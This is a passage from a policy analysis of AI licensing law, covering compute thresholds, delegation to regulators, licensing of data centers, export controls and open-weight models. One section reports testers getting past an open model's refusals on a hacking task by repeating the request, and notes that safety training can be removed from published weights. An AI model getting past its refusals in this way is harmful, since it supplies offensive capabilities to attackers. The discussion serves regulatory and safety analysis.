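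A power only to raise the thresholds makes sense for the dollar amounts, since inflation and industry growth push more companies over them. It also assures smaller developers that the regulator cannot widen coverage without Congress. For compute, it conflicts with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether the Under Secretary could repeal an increase that went too far, and nothing in it would permit a compute threshold below 10^26.

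The instructions are also circular. The Under Secretary must set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers whose activities present "catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model as one above the threshold. Under a literal reading, a model below the threshold can never present catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. A drafter who copies the clause should define the risk without mentioning frontier models.

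Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

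California twice considered letting officials update the coverage rules by regulation, but neither proposal became law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, according to Legiplex, a database of bills. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

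The final text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's main definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor keeping a compute threshold. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a one-way federal threshold could influence California's. Its web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited public comments until June 1, 2026.

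### A cheap, dangerous model

Suppose that in 2028 Pell, the invented 40-person company, trains a new model from scratch with 8 × 10^24 operations, and the model is as good at planning cyberattacks as 2026 models that took 10^26 operations to train. This would be unremarkable under the table's assumptions. With the chips and the $2 hourly price used earlier, the run would cost about $9 million.

In the EU, the Commission could try to designate the model without changing any general rule. It could also lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, but that would put extra duties on every harmless general-purpose model between that level and 10^25. Lowering the threshold would be a poor response to a single model, but a good one if dangerous models had become common in that range.

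The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary no way to cover Pell's model. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would not help either, because it reaches only frontier models and certain models derived from them. It is also unclear whether a state could regulate the model. The bill bars states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks or to get approval connected with them, and that clause refers to "an AI model" of any size. A state could argue that small models fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and a court might rule either way. Trahan's revision would preempt only weaker state laws, but the changes Lau and colleagues report do not include a power to lower the threshold.

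The Senate bill would have let the commerce secretary recommend covering models like Pell's, because the recommendations concern dangerous abilities. But if Congress had just received a set of recommendations, the next might be two years away, and Congress would still have to pass a law. California would get recommendations every year, but the Department of Technology must aim the definition at models "at the frontier", and Pell's model is well behind it. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports of serious incidents involving smaller models, so the state might not know about the problem.

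Under SB 1047, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have changed the condition that training cost more than $100 million, so the law would have failed to keep its coverage up to date. An agency needs to be able to adjust every part of a coverage test, because any fixed part will still limit what the law covers.

### How much Congress can delegate

Congress can avoid these failures by giving a regulator broad power to redefine coverage, but American courts have become more skeptical of such power and can object to it on three grounds.

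One risk is that the statute does not clearly give the regulator the job of updating the coverage rules. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on deference to agencies, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a regulator's reading of an ambiguous statute prevails only if it persuades the judge. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with an energy law that covers a "small electric motor". In 2010 the Energy Department defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower were not small, but in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today a judge would probably compare the two definitions and choose the better one.

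The same dispute could arise over AI. Suppose a statute covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as an early version of SB 1047 did. If a regulator announced that the equivalent figure in 2028 was 10^25, a developer that had trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could sue, arguing that Congress had never authorized anyone to set a yearly number. An explicit instruction to "define and update" the threshold removes most of that risk. But an instruction to update the amount of compute may not let the regulator switch to another measure.

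Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress also cannot hand over its lawmaking power without guidance. The standard is easy to meet, since a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. The Court declined to tighten the standard in June 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy program by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It still expects more guidance where an agency has more power, and a licensing agency that can stop a company from operating has considerable power.

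The third ground is the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a licensing law that tells the Commerce Department to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions for coverage. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that needs little compute. A skeptical court could decide that Congress had not clearly authorized so large an expansion, even though the statute's words seem to allow it.

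Narrow authority may therefore be useless when the technology changes, while broad authority invites lawsuits. The statute can avoid both problems by giving the regulator broad powers for a specific purpose. A clause could read: "The regulator may by rule raise or lower the compute threshold, or replace it with a test of capabilities, so that this Act covers models able to cause the harms listed in section 2." The statute should add that these powers apply even if using them brings a new industry or many more developers under the license.

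### Deadlines, expiry dates and emergency rules

A regulator with clear power to update its rules can still be too slow. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. The FRONTIER Act would lengthen the final wait to at least 180 days. If a rule took a year to write and six months to take effect, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold over that time at a rate of threefold a year, and about fifteenfold at sixfold a year. So a regulator should base the threshold on the compute it expects to be needed when the rule takes effect.

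Congress can shorten the process, because it created the comment requirement and can exempt a rule from White House review. A licensing law could require an annual review and a final rule within six months of any finding that the threshold is wrong. The licensing office would need enough staff to meet these deadlines, however. The FRONTIER Act would give its office 180 days to write three sets of regulations but no funding, although an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

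The law should also say which definition applies if the agency misses its deadline for an update. SB 1047 provided that its original definition would stay in force until the agency adopted a new one, which is safer than letting a definition expire on a fixed date with no replacement. If a court strikes down an update, the earlier definition should apply again.

In an emergency, an agency can already skip the comment period if it shows "good cause", but a court may later disagree. Congress could instead authorize the regulator to lower the threshold at once when tests find a dangerous ability in several models below it. The emergency rule should lapse after, say, 180 days unless the regulator has confirmed it through the ordinary process, so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent by neglect. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act lapse after 45 or 90 days, and renewing one requires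 a new finding based on current facts.

A regulator can update its rules quickly when the law allows it. The Commerce Department's November rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies took effect three days after the department issued it. The export control law exempts the department from the usual rulemaking procedure, but a new AI regulator would not have that exemption unless Congress granted it.

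Congress might also set a floor of 10^24 operations, below which only a new law could move the threshold. This would reassure universities and show a court that the regulator's discretion has limits. But the floor would also become outdated, since at the sixfold rate, abilities that took 10^26 operations would need only 10^24 after about 31 months.

Changing the threshold also affects existing models. If the regulator lowers it, developers of models already on the market should get interim licenses, as existing companies would when the law first took effect. If the regulator raises it, the law would no longer cover some licensed models, and their security conditions would end. A model that showed a dangerous ability in testing should stay licensed until its developer shows that the danger has passed.

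## Licensing data centers and cloud providers

Every coverage rule described so far relies on developers to report their own training runs honestly. The companies that run the chips could give a regulator a second source of information, and a law could require them to hold a license too.

### Why compute providers could act as gatekeepers

A large data center is easier for a regulator to find than a training run. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, so the local power company has to plan for it. Few companies can afford to build at that scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that banks far outnumber the companies that can supply computing power for frontier AI, and that most of those suppliers serve several AI developers. A provider can also cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas a chip maker has little control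 over a chip after selling it.

Governments already use private companies as intermediaries. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding. Heim and his co-authors propose four similar roles for compute providers:

- As securers, they protect the weights, training methods and data on their machines.
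- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check who the customer is and whether its declared use matches what the machines are doing.
- As enforcers, they refuse, slow or end service to customers that break the rules.

Cloud providers already do much of the work of securing systems and keeping records for commercial reasons. Enforcement would give a compute license most of its value, because a provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer showed its own license. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests licensing the providers themselves, since a government would depend on them to screen developers. Many countries license the operators of power and water systems in the same way.

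### What a provider can see

The paper's account of what providers know draws on privacy policies, public data and interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows | Can the customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
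| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, probably by slowing the work |
| Activity inside each chip | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the operations | Partly, probably by slowing the work |
| Code, training data and model | No, by design | What the customer is making | Not applicable |

A large pretraining run is fairly easy to recognize because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little outside traffic. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software sorted computing jobs by the type of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Frontier runs are rare, so even at that accuracy most flagged jobs could be harmless. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs and five were frontier runs, a 5 percent error rate would flag about 50 harmless jobs along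 with the five. The provider would have to ask those customers what they were doing before it reported anyone.

A provider can check that a developer has a license, but not whether the developer follows the license's conditions. For example, it can't tell whether a customer ran a required safety test, trained on data about viruses, or put an unlicensed model into service. Trusted execution environments might eventually help. These are sealed areas of a chip that can produce a signed statement about the work done there without revealing the code or data. Nvidia's H100 chip has one, but developers had not yet fully proved the technique in commercial use when the paper appeared.

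Cloud providers are only moderately good at security. According to the paper, a careful provider and a careful customer together can stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. A compute license could set a higher security standard for any site that holds frontier model weights, which would benefit every developer using the site.

### Microsoft's proposal and the customer checks that stalled

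In May 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing AI data centers in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. A new government agency would license highly capable models, and developers could run those models only in licensed data centers. Data center operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety. If AI controlled systems such as electrical grids, the data center would be able to stop it if the developer's own controls failed. Developers would have to know which cloud their models ran on, and for sensitive uses the company dealing with the customer would have to know who that customer was.

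Microsoft would have been among the first companies able to meet those standards, and small providers might have lost their AI customers to Microsoft. That does not make the proposal wrong, but a legislature that adopts it should publish the standards and license operators of any size that meet them.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have put duties on data center operators without licensing them. It applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", a group of machines joined by fast networking that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

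- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the internet addresses and times of each access
- hold records of these checks for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was training or running there.

SB 53, its successor, dropped these duties. In Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act also had a clause on data centers.

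In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. It based the reporting duty on President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, but the identity checks on an order that President Trump issued in January 2021. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

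The proposal was both too broad and too narrow, since it would have required identity checks for a foreign student renting one machine but not for an American company training the world's largest model. Critics, including an advisory committee on telecommunications, thought that checking all foreign customers would do little against hackers and would hurt American providers abroad. The proposal left out domestic customers because the emergency powers the government relied on cover dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act, which Biden's order used to require other reports, lets officials collect information but does not set up continuing supervision of domestic customers. Congress would need to pass a new law to create a know-your-customer rule that covers American developers.

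### How large a data center to license

Biden's order required owners to report clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same figure SB 1047 used. A cluster of that size can perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about 29 days at 40 percent of peak speed. A cluster a tenth as large takes ten times as long.

| Capacity (operations a second, at 16 bits) | Approximate number of H100 chips | Time for 10^26 operations at full speed | Time at 40 percent |
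|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| 2.5 × 10^19 | 25,000 | 46 days | 116 days |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 7.5 × 10^17 | 760 | 4.2 years | 10.6 years |

The second row is the data center that Tarn, the invented laboratory, used in an earlier example. It can train a model with more than 10^26 operations in less than four months, but it has only a quarter of the capacity at which SB 1047 would have given its operator any duties. The bill would have covered Tarn's model but not the data center that trained it. Heim and colleagues criticize the threshold in Biden's order for the same reason.

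A drafter can avoid this by deriving the capacity threshold from the training compute threshold. It should equal the compute threshold divided by the length in seconds of the longest run the law is meant to cover, and by the share of peak speed that chips reach. To cover any site that could perform 10^26 operations within 180 days at 40 percent of peak speed, the capacity threshold should be about 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, or roughly 16,000 H100s. For runs of up to a year, it would be about half that. If the regulator later changes the compute threshold, the capacity threshold should change with it.

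The law should also state the arithmetic precision at which computing capacity is measured. Chips such as the H100 perform about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so an operator could otherwise report either of two figures for the same data center.

Site capacity is a good test of who needs an operating license with security conditions. It works less well for know-your-customer duties, because a huge data center might rent small amounts of computing power to thousands of unrelated customers. Those duties should depend on how much capacity one customer can use at once.

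### The data center authorizations of January 2025

The United States has come closest to licensing data centers through export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Some close allies had almost unrestricted access, countries under an American arms embargo had none, and dozens of others, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap on computing power.

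A company could get around the cap by having the government approve it as a data center operator. The rule created two kinds of approval, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a universal authorization, which let them build data centers around the world without applying each time. Companies from any other country not under an arms embargo could get a national authorization to build in specified places. Neither kind permitted building in an embargoed country. A national authorization could give one company more than six times the computing power that the rule otherwise allowed its whole country.

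Both approvals came with conditions on security and access, and the rule limited how a company with universal authorization could spread its capacity among countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The universal authorization is the best American model for a compute license, because the government would have examined the operator once and then let it expand within limits. But it was meant to control where computing power went, and an authorized company did not need approval for each model it trained.

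Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to begin, that it would not enforce them. The department formally rescinded the rule, including both authorizations, in November 2026.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The replacement targets remote access, a practice that grew out of earlier controls. Since 2022 Chinese companies have been unable to buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI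 chips*, 2026).

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries on a list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries also count. The rule formally governs the movement of goods, but it also reaches data center operators because it treats a change of use as a new transfer. An operator that had no part in importing its chips can therefore need a license before it accepts a Chinese customer, and the rule makes no exception for American-run sites abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sites already serving such customers at that scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain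 a license. Dechert says applications are reviewed case by case, which by itself gives applicants little idea of what the department will accept.

Suppliers must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, or the department will presume that it knew of a forbidden use. The checks must also extend beyond the immediate customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule covers a site whose customer is based in an unlisted country but trains models for a Chinese company. The only exception is for systems that do nothing but recommend products or content.

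This is a real compute license, because the operator needs permission before it supplies computing power and a lack of information counts against the operator. But it appears to apply only to hardware outside the United States, so a data center in the United States could rent the same chips to the same Chinese customer without this license.

The threshold also shows that the license serves a different purpose from a frontier AI license. It is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced as a measure for chips. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the threshold is therefore 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. TechCrunch calculated that this is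 about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A site of that size would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, or more than two at 8 bits (last row of the table). The rule's threshold is less than one percent of the capacity in SB 1047, and a domestic license with a threshold that low would cover many data centers that will never train a frontier model. But the threshold makes sense for limiting what Chinese companies can do, because 750 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could in about four months perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. They could also run finished models for many customers.

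The rule has a weak legal basis, for much the same reason as the controls on Anthropic's models. The export bureau had supported a pending bill, already passed by the House, to extend its powers to remote access. The bureau now says that its 2023 rules already covered some of these arrangements and that companies in violation should report themselves. A licensing statute should state plainly that providing computing power is a regulated activity, so that providers do not discover years later that they needed permission.

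### Chips that need a renewable license

A government could also build the license into the hardware. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid cryptographic license, an idea known as offline licensing:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a public key, a number that lets the chip recognize files signed by the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a license file for that chip, allowing a certain number of operations.
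3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner loads a new file.

The chip does not need an internet connection, so an owner cannot escape the limit by disconnecting it. A counter inside the chip prevents the owner from loading the same file twice.

Much of the technology for government-controlled locks on AI chips exists. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, found that leading AI chips already had many of the required features, though these needed strengthening against skilled attackers. Intel sells server processors with extra functions that customers unlock by buying a license. But no AI chip on sale appears to have a lock that a government controls. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" into chips would help hackers and hostile actors.

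In 2021 Nvidia put a lock on one of its graphics cards to limit how fast it could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks the company accidentally published software that removed the limit. A lock that enforced a government license would attract more determined attackers, who would have the chips in their own buildings. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could unlock every chip, and a mistake by the authority could shut down hospitals and banks. The millions of chips already in use would remain unlocked unless their owners accepted new software.

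Even a secure lock measures only how many operations a chip performs. In a run of 10^26 operations, each of Tarn's 25,000 chips performs about 4 × 10^21, and a chip could use the same allowance to answer customers' questions. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed a second kind of lock, which would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. That would make large runs difficult while leaving small groups of chips usable, but it would also hamper companies that need large clusters for other work. For now, offline licensing merits research funding, but a law should not depend on it.

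### Developers that own their data centers

Google trains its models on chips that it designs and runs itself. A compute license for such a company would add a right to inspect its buildings, but the company's records as a provider would not be an independent check on its reports as a developer. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules even when a company uses its own machines internally. They also worry that close partners, such as OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, might agree to report falsely because both sides profit from fast progress.

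Proposed remedies for misreporting include spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, a register of chip sales and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. A register would work well for companies that buy chips from Nvidia. For chips that Google designs itself, the information would have to come from the factory that makes them. The regulator could also compare reported use with electricity bills, which come from an outside company. It couldn't work out from the bills exactly how many operations a site performed, but a whole cluster would be hard to hide.

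### Splitting a run or moving it abroad

A developer can split a training run among providers so that none of them sees all of it. Tarn could rent 25,000 chips from four providers in turn, moving its latest checkpoint each time. Each provider would count about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well below 10^26. Bank customers similarly split large payments into small ones to avoid a report. The paper proposes monitoring how fast a customer can compute as well as the total, since all four providers would see Tarn computing at 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second.

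That does not help if Tarn rents 2,500 chips from each of ten providers at once. The 2024 paper assumed that large training runs needed chips in one place, but Google had already reported training its largest Gemini model across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5. Those companies had fast connections between the sites. Training across ten unrelated providers would work much less well, and the models that volunteers and startups have trained over ordinary internet connections are far smaller than frontier models. But this kind of training is improving, so a license should cover linked sites. The November export rule counts data centers together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. Providers also need to send their reports on large customers to one authority in a common format, since no provider can add up what the others supplied.

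Foreign data centers are harder to regulate. Chinese customers' shift to Southeast Asia shows how quickly demand can move when one country restricts supply. An American developer that faced delays at home could likewise rent computing power abroad. It would then escape a license for American data centers, but not a model license that covered American developers wherever they trained. The United States can pressure foreign operators because so many of them use American chips, and the Commerce Department has threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. But enforcement is slow. The department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, in 2024, and a criminal investigation was still open in November 2026 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*,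 2026).

Heim and his co-authors would prefer common international standards, like those against money laundering. Countries that adopted them could get easier access to advanced chips. This arrangement would work only while the participating countries led in chip making, and some governments might prefer to attract data centers with lighter rules.

### Privacy, and computing power used to run models

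A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to collect information about its customers for the government. If the rule covers only customers able to train a frontier model, it affects a handful of companies and hardly any private individuals. Commercial secrecy remains a concern, because the size and timing of a training run would interest a competitor or a foreign spy. Providers could keep the detailed records and report only totals above the threshold, plus any evidence of a violation. Foreign customers may still distrust American providers. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a rule that sends customers' details to Washington would face similar objections.

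The larger gap concerns models that are already trained. Running a stolen or unlicensed model takes far less computing power than training it, and a provider can't see which model a customer is running. It can tell when a customer is running something on a large scale, which matters because the scale limits how many copies of the model can work at once. A provider looking only for large pretraining runs would not have flagged the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they ran on models that were already trained.

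The distinction between training a model and running it is less useful for reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model to generate attempts at tasks. A developer could describe this as testing or customer service, and the chips' activity might not show otherwise. A compute license should therefore count all the capacity a customer uses and make the customer responsible for showing that the work was not training. The developer's logs could settle most disputes, but only a regulator with power over the developer could demand them.

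## Open-weight models and academic developers

A regulator can demand a developer's logs or order the developer to shut down a model only while the developer controls that model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone can then run a copy on their own machines. University researchers depend heavily on such copies, so rules on open weights also affect academic work.

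### What a license loses when the weights are public

Suppose Tarn, the invented laboratory, gets a license for a model and publishes its weights. Six months later, testers find that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator can revoke Tarn's license, but every existing copy will still work. Tarn cannot filter requests or ban users, because it does not know who has the model. The terms of the download may forbid harmful uses, but Tarn would have to find violators and sue them, possibly abroad.

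The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the nonprofit SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test.

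A regulator deciding whether to allow publication should therefore judge the model as if it had no safeguards. It also has to settle everything before publication, since it cannot grant a narrow permission first and withdraw it later.

### Four choices for a drafter

| Choice | Nearest example | Effect on a developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Require a license | China's draft export catalogue | It would need a license for the strongest models, which officials would normally grant automatically |
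| Set a stricter standard | New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025 | It had to test what others could do by modifying the model |
| Exempt models below a threshold | EU AI Act | It escapes some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Exempt all published models | American export rule of January 2025 | It needed no license, however large the model |

A law that requires a license for deployment can also cover publishing a model's weights, depending on how it defines deployment. In the text on the New York State Senate website, the amended RAISE Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That clearly includes posting the weights, but the definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under such a rule, Meta could have argued that its restricted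 release of LLaMA, whose weights soon leaked, was for evaluation. In a licensing law, the exclusion should apply only if the evaluators work on the developer's machines or meet the same security conditions as the developer.

A deployment license with one standard for all models has another weakness. If safeguards count in a model's favor, an open-weight model could pass because of protections that users will remove soon after release.

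The 2025 version of the RAISE Act did not mention open models, but it came closer to a standard that would be harder for them to meet. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer had to describe how it tested whether others could modify the model, run it with more computing power or use it to create another frontier model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The National Law Review notes that, unlike California's SB 1047, the bill did not require a "kill switch". The 2026 amendments removed the testing requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

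A licensing law could make the stricter standard explicit. Testers would get the weights, a fixed budget for further training and several weeks to try to draw out each listed ability. The developer could publish the weights only if the testers failed. The law could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, so that the regulator had some evidence from real use. The most capable models would often not qualify for release, but their developers could still sell access to them.

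The EU's AI Act exempts the developer of a free and open-source general-purpose model from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its design. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its terms forbid commercial use or the developer charges for it.

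The exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. Developers of the largest open and closed models therefore have the same duties, including reducing risks, although developers of open models can do much less about those risks after release. The Act does not resolve what happens if the Commission designates a model that is already public. The Commission can order a recall, but the developer can only delete the copies it holds.

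### The American export rule on weights

The January 2025 rule that created authorizations for foreign data centers also controlled model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes a new classification, 4E091, for certain closed models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives its threshold as more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, and it included a warning to American cloud providers about foreign companies that train a model through an American subsidiary and then take the weights.

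The control did not cover published weights. A developer would have needed a license to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but could have posted them for the whole world, including that company, without one. This follows an old principle of American export law, which generally does not restrict published information. Exempting published information makes sense if the aim is to protect secrets, because publication ends the secrecy, but much less sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

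Publishing a model could also remove controls on closed ones. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule did not control a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone published a leading model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need an export license. One foreign release could have removed the license requirement for a whole group of American models.

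But the comparison was based on compute, and strong open models may not need much of it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Publishing them would not have moved the American threshold, even if they could do everything a controlled model could.

It was also unclear how a company would find the compute total of a competitor's open model if the competitor had not reported it. Companies could classify their own models using official guidance and technical opinions, or ask the Commerce Department. The department never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how well this would have worked.

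### China's draft catalogue of October 2026

China publishes a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a license for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The revision was still a draft when the firm wrote on November 17.

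For large models, the licensing entry covers the weights and also checkpoints, source code, design, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which means among the top ten in the world in public evaluations.

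ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold by October 20, but four exceed the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models with many parameters that use only a few of them at a time. A compute threshold tends to miss such models. A developer can also evade the parameter threshold by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters. The third test is the vaguest. Its rankings can concern overall performance, specialist skills, number of uses, safety or training efficiency, so a model could apparently need an export license because it ranked among the ten safest. The draft also does not say who would compile the rankings.

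The ministry's explanation, in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), makes the outcome depend on how a model leaves the country.

| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, online software or a light version on users' devices | No export license |
| Weights installed in the company's own overseas cloud | License, which can be automatic |
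| Weights installed on a foreign customer's machines | License |
| Open-source release | Automatic license or similar easing |
| Technology that is already public | No export license |

Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's aims of keeping AI under human control and preventing misuse. But these categories mainly protect technology. A foreign criminal could use a restricted model through an app without a license, while a foreign hospital that wanted the weights on its own computers would need its supplier to get one. ChinaTalk reads the large-model entry as mainly an intellectual property measure. The proposed bans, such as the one on AI that writes and mutates malicious code, address security more directly.

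As described, an automatic license for open-source releases would give the government advance notice but would not involve a decision about safety. Officials might still be able to refuse a license. The ministry did not explain whether the easier treatment would cover a model that contained a banned technology. A company that published its weights without a license might argue that the technology was now public and therefore outside the rule, so the final text needs to specify that only lawful publication counts.

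One part of the announcement has applied since October 16. A company must now register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts licensing model weights among these transactions. Open-source release is not on the list by name, but ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-source release. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports a claim by an account linked to the state broadcaster that both companies had registered and completed procedures for open-sourcing. This suggests that officials expect developers to tell them about a release beforehand. The exclusion for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before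 the final catalogue takes effect.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A license that blocks a model's publication prevents less harm if people can already download a comparable model. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

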